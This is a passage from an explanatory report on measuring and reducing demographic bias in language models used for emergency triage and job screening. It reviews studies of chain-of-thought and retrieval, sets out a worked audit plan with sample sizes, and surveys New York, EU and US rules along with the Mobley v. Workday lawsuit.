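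Lee and colleagues also report that chain-of-thought reduced bias. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the average levels of White men and Native Hawaiian women shrank from 0.66 to 0.23. But the published averages are consistent with a group of 65 patients for the ordinary prompt and 129 for chain-of-thought. If the averages cover different patients, the change in the gap may not be due to the prompt.

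The best-known evidence from 2026 that reasoning reduces bias comes from radiology. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each in eight versions that varied the patient's race and sex. The models worked from either a written description of the scan or the images. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt, four when they told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times within one answer and reconcile the results, and none with chain-of-thought prompting.

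This apparent trend may be due to chance, because the researchers made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, which is the number they found. The comparisons also overlap, so false positives tend to come in clusters. For example, with the basic prompt and images, GPT-5's low score for Black women produced two significant results, one when compared with White women and one when compared with Hispanic women.

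The sizes of the differences changed much less than the count. The odds ratios between groups ranged from 0.85 to 1.19 with the basic prompt and from 0.89 to 1.12 with chain-of-thought. Horiuchi and colleagues did not test whether the prompt changed the gap between groups, so the study is weak evidence that reasoning reduces bias.

The two tasks also differ in ways that could matter. A radiology case has one correct diagnosis, and reasoning may lead the model to it whoever the patient is. Triage divides a continuous range of urgency into five levels, so a slight change in how the model weighs a symptom can move a borderline patient to a different level. Horiuchi and colleagues measured accuracy, which stays the same when the model switches from one wrong diagnosis to another, whereas a flip rate counts every change. They also had radiologists judge the answers, which avoids the risk of software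 extracting the wrong number from a response. GPT-5 can reason before answering without being told to, so asking it to think step by step may have changed little.

Built-in reasoning may need to be tested separately from a chain-of-thought instruction. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* compared 24 combinations of models and settings, some with built-in reasoning on and some with it off. None of the 1,386 differences between patient groups in its larger study remained significant after correction. The settings mattered far more than the patient's identity: the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the combination. These results suggest that reasoning is unlikely to always create a large bias in clinical decisions, though the study's estimates were less precise for opioids than for pain ratings.

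The strongest evidence against a hospital adding a generic chain-of-thought instruction is DeepSeek's larger gap and the loss of agreement in two separate triage studies. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning seemed to remove a racial gap until they told the models to be more selective, so even an instruction that appears to reduce bias needs testing at the level of strictness the hospital will use.

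### Retrieving guidelines and past cases

Another approach is to give the model better information through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the patient and adds it to the prompt. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026), Wong tested this on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital. The system gave DeepSeek-V3 relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and similar cases from a set of 3,000 other visits to the same hospital. Senior nurses decided the correct triage level for each visit without seeing the original one.

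Retrieval raised kappa from 0.80 to 0.90 and the share of exact matches from 54% to 80%. When the five levels were grouped into three bands, the share of patients ranked too urgent fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, while undertriage stayed below 2%. The main outcomes were accuracy and agreement with the senior nurses, and secondary analyses covered safety, but none of these outcomes measures demographic bias.

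Lee and colleagues tested retrieval of past cases alone. Their software found the 120 earlier patients with the most similar complaints, kept the 40 whose vital signs were closest, and gave GPT-4o those cases with their triage levels. On the Boston records, kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.65 and undertriage fell from 31.8% to 14.3%, although overtriage rose from 11.4% to 18.4%. Lee and colleagues did not test whether retrieval changed the demographic gaps.

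Better accuracy could reduce bias by making the model less likely to rely on stereotypes, but using past cases can also reproduce nurses' mistakes. Suppose nurses often assigned level 3 to women with chest pain who should have been assigned level 2. If the software searches by the whole record, it will tend to retrieve other women's cases for a female patient, along with those errors. If it searches only by complaint and vital signs, as Lee and colleagues' system did, it retrieves the same examples for the male and female versions of a case.

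Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, changed the race and sex of patients in medical questions and compared the documents the software retrieved. The sets overlapped by only 61% to 76%, depending on the model, prompt and questions. A hospital can prevent these differences by removing race and sex from the search while leaving relevant details, such as pregnancy, in the case description the model reads.

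### Combining answers to swapped versions

Ji and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they swapped the patient's race and sex in the same question, then took the most common answer across the versions as final. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this reduced the largest gap in accuracy between groups from 13 points to 7. Chain-of-thought alone reduced it to 10.

This result is weak evidence about clinical use because the model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, performed so poorly. Its accuracy rose from 18.7% to 22.9%, but guessing among four options would give 25%. The remaining 7-point gap in accuracy between groups is also puzzling, because accuracy can't differ between groups if every version of a question receives the same final answer. Some experiments varied only race or only sex, which may explain the gap.

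Young and Matthews propose a similar method for triage, in which the model rates the male and female versions of each record and the hospital uses the more common answer. They report no results. The rule is also incomplete, because neither answer is more common when the two versions get different ratings.

One solution is to rate each case as both male and female and use the more urgent level whenever the two ratings disagree. At baseline, DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the male version in about 3.8%, so about 8% of women and 4% of men would move to a more urgent level under this rule. This would close the gap without lowering anyone's rating, but it would also overtriage more patients, which can lengthen the wait for others.

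A hospital could add a third version of the record with no stated sex and use the middle of the three triage levels, which avoids raising the level every time the versions disagree. Both methods keep the patient's age and treat men and women alike if the rest of the record is the same. They also remove medically justified differences between the sexes, so hospitals shouldn't use them for pregnancy or for complaints that depend on anatomy.

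## Auditing a system in use

Fairness instructions, blinding and step-by-step reasoning can each reduce bias in one model and fail in another, so an employer or hospital has to test the system it runs. That system includes the model, the prompt, the settings, the software that reads the answers, the cut-off and the staff who act on the results. Changing any of these can change the gap between demographic groups.

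### A working procedure

1. Record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the cut-off. Providers often offer a general model name that they can move to a newer version, so the deployer should request a dated version where one exists.
2. Collect realistic cases. An employer needs its own job advertisements and résumés like those it receives. A hospital needs its own triage notes, including the badly written ones.
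3. Before seeing any results, set the largest acceptable gap, choose which jobs or complaints to analyse separately, and decide what will happen if the system fails. Clinicians should also list the details that ought to change a patient's rating.
4. Run the matched pairs, prompt variants and repeat runs in random order.
5. Let the model judge live cases for a few weeks while staff make the decisions without seeing its answers.
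6. Once the system is in use, log the prompt, model version, raw answer, extracted decision and final human decision for every case.
7. Repeat the audit after every change of model, prompt or cut-off.

The raw answers matter because the software that extracts decisions from them can make mistakes. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work and hiring. Its software scored some disagreements in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral, an error that affected 4.92% of responses. A deployer that keeps only the extracted decisions could not find or correct such an error.

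A small fixed test can catch unannounced changes to the system. The deployer could save 500 cases and rerun them every week. If 3% of answers normally change between runs but 12% change one week, part of the system has probably changed, and the deployer should repeat the full audit.

### One plan in numbers

An employer that wants to know whether its yes-or-no screening model treats Black-named and White-named applicants alike might set the largest acceptable gap in yes rates at 2 percentage points in either direction. The model passes if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −2 and +2, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive, and the employer has to test more pairs of applications.

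Showing that a gap is smaller than 2 points takes more pairs than detecting a 2-point gap. The usual sample-size formula adds 1.96 and 0.84, but here 1.28 replaces the 0.84 because chance could push the estimate too far in either direction. Suppose 6% of pairs are discordant and the employer makes four pairs for each job posting. With a correlation of 0.2 between pairs from the same posting, the correction for clusters is 1.6:

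*n* ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.06 × 1.6 / 0.02² ≈ 2,520 pairs

The test uses four résumé pairs for each of 630 postings, and an unbiased model would pass it about 80% of the time. Adding résumés can only partly make up for having fewer postings. With fewer than about 315 postings, no number of résumés would give the same precision for the employer's future vacancies. An employer with too few postings would have to accept a wider margin or limit its conclusion to the postings it tested.

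| Part of the audit | Cases | Versions | Prompts | Runs | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 300 pairs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Prompt in use | 2,520 pairs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10,080 |
| Reworded and reordered prompts | 2,520 pairs | 2 | 4 | 1 | 20,160 |
| Another name from the same group | 2,520 résumés | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,520 |
| Required qualification removed | 630 résumés | 1 | 1 | 1 | 630 |
| Total | | | | | 34,590 |

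The pilot checks the assumption that 6% of pairs are discordant. The second run of the prompt in use gives the repeat-run flip rate, and the extra name shows how much any change of name affects the model's decisions. The weakened résumés test whether missing qualifications affect those decisions.

Each prompt's gap would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the plan could reliably detect a rewording that moved the gap by about 2.4 points (somewhat more after correcting for four comparisons), but it could easily miss a 1-point shift. The employer should apply the pass rule only to the prompt in use, because an unbiased model would pass on all five prompts only about a third of the time if the results were independent.

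Gao and colleagues used one prompt for all 48,048 calls per model in their race comparison, but a single employer learns more by using other wordings for some of its calls.

A hospital can use the same plan by swapping the patient's sex in triage records and comparing how often each version receives the less urgent level. Triage decisions may change more often under the swap. If only one version receives the less urgent level in 12% of pairs, and each pair comes from a different patient, a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 3,150 pairs. The hospital would need a separate sample of that size to draw an equally precise conclusion about chest pain alone.

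### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-known law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that calls the output one factor among several may therefore decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

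The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and their combinations. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this a "disparate impact audit" because the law requires it to measure only unequal outcomes, and only by race and gender. The law sets no minimum impact ratio (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025), so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

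For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but 15% of the men and 5% of the women reach the top tenth. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, while an employer that interviews only the top tenth would have a ratio of 0.33.

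The auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool is a language model, those employers could be using different prompts, and the pooled ratio would hide any differences in their results.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems for hiring and for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Providers will have to check their data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Employers and hospitals will have to monitor the systems while using them. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

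None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems among the changes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring and emergency triage. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The technical standards are also late. One, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

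Auditors need sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to compare outcomes for real groups. A new article in the amended AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Since January 2026, the US state of Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment-discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep records for four years. The regulations don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether the employer ran one.

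Federal enforcement has pulled back. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI. In April 2025 President Trump also directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory behind claims of unequal outcomes, to enforce civil rights laws. Applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

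The main federal rule for clinical tools comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation gave hospitals until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar information, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but it prescribes no test or threshold.

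| Rule | What it examines | Would it detect prompt sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by race and sex | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Data, accuracy, robustness and monitoring | Only if the tests vary the prompt |
| Illinois and California | Discriminatory effects, with no set test | Only if the employer tests for it |
| Section 1557 | Efforts to find and reduce the risk | Only if the hospital tests for it |

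### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched US case on AI hiring began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies. The plaintiffs now allege discrimination based on race, age, sex and disability.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly denied Workday's request to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit. The ruling let those claims continue but did not certify a class. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) still calls the case a "proposed class action". In a January order, Lin (2026) had removed the plaintiffs' deadline to request class certification, after criticising their lawyers for "troubling delays".

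The age claim has gone further. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, which people over 40 have to opt in to join. In 2026, HR Dive reports, she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately.

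Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the June ruling. The plaintiffs can use California law even if they live elsewhere, because they allege that Workday runs its screening from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. She let a claim proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave.

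Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. Such a tool could still discriminate by proxy if it treated continuous employment as a qualification and marked down people who stopped work because of illness. When asked, all ten models in Guey and colleagues' study gave answers that leaned towards the view that candidates with an employment gap are equally capable, but a model can give that answer and still score a résumé with a gap lower. An auditor would have to compare the scores of résumés that are identical except for the gap.

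Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs suing the company can't see the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in May a magistrate judge ruled the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the results to a regulator. The judge also found that Workday had no right to obtain its customers' applicant data on demand. An employer that buys screening software should therefore keep its own logs and sign a contract that gives it access to the vendor's test results.

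### Whether audits have reduced bias

There is no good evidence that Local Law 144 has reduced bias. Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find, and had 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

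In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex; none came from comparing men and women overall. But an audit contains many ratios, and some groups are small, so a low ratio in half the audits doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

Missing information about race and sex, a problem in 83% of the audits, makes the ratios less reliable still. Suppose an audit lists 200 Black applicants, 90 of whom the tool selected, and the most-selected group has a rate of 50%. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. If another 100 applicants didn't state their race, the most extreme possibilities are that all were Black and the tool selected none or all of them:

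90 / 300 = 30%, a ratio of 0.60

190 / 300 = 63%, a ratio of 1.27

Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. When an employer has too little data of its own, the law permits test data, which 16% of the reports used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores could not show how the tool treats people.

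A comparison of audits from 2023 and 2024 might have shown whether bias fell, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up. Some follow-ups reused data from the same period, while others used newer data or a mixture. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio changed because the tool was different or because the applicants were. Employers with poor results may also have been more likely to stop publishing, which would make the remaining ratios look better even if no tool had improved.

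Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the city agency found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

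A vendor could produce better evidence by running the same matched pairs through the old and new versions of its system and publishing both gaps. To show that the audit caused the improvement, researchers would also need a comparison group, such as similar tools whose developers received their audit results a year later.

### Human reviewers and biased advice

Many employers and hospitals rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each round, across 16 occupations. They had either no advice or simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one race.

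Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures automatic associations between groups and traits. This raised the chance of choosing candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job by 13%, but didn't eliminate the bias.

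The main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI wasn't an obvious mistake in any single round. Real reviewers have the same difficulty, because a preference for one group shows up only across many decisions. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and experienced recruiters might resist the advice more often.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022) found a similar effect and a possible remedy in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls about men in a mental-health crisis and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. Without advice, their decisions didn't depend on the man's race or religion. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men.

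The wording of the advice made a large difference. When the model only flagged a risk of violence and recommended no action, participants' decisions stayed unbiased, even though the flags were just as biased as the recommendations. Choosing between police and medical help is different from assigning a triage level, so a hospital can't assume that flags would work as well in triage. It could test this by comparing the decisions of nurses who see a suggested ESI level with those of nurses who see only a list of warning signs.

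The deployer can rely on human review as a safeguard only if someone measures its effect. The deployer can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and hide the model's advice in a random 10% of cases. If the gap between groups in final decisions is 1 point when the advice is hidden and 5 points when it is visible, the reviewers are passing on the model's bias. The deployer should also check how often reviewers overrule the model for each group, since they could add a bias of their own.

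### Published guidelines

TRIPOD-LLM (2025), a detailed checklist for reporting medical studies of language models, covers the model version, prompts and settings. For hiring, Knowledge at Wharton advises organisations to audit each use separately. DLA Piper advises employers to list their tools, document their compliance and consider having lawyers carry out a privileged review of existing audits. A privileged review may reduce an employer's legal risk, but it could also keep the findings from applicants.

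Researchers have tested only some of the common advice for its effect on bias.

| Advice | Tested for its effect on bias? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names from résumés | Yes | Stops reactions to the name, but other cues remain |
| Add a fairness instruction | Yes, in hiring and triage | Helps some models and makes others worse |
| Ask the model to reason first | Yes, in hiring and triage | Inconsistent |
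| Have a person review the output | Yes, in experiments | People often follow biased recommendations |
| Show warning signs instead of a recommendation | Yes, in one emergency experiment | Prevented the bias from spreading |
| Publish a yearly audit | No controlled test | Unknown |
| Report the model version, prompt and settings | No | Unknown, but necessary for repeating an audit |

The untested advice can still be worth following. Recording the model version won't make decisions fairer, but if the gap between groups later widens, auditors can use the log to check whether the provider changed the model, a manager edited the prompt or a different group of people applied.
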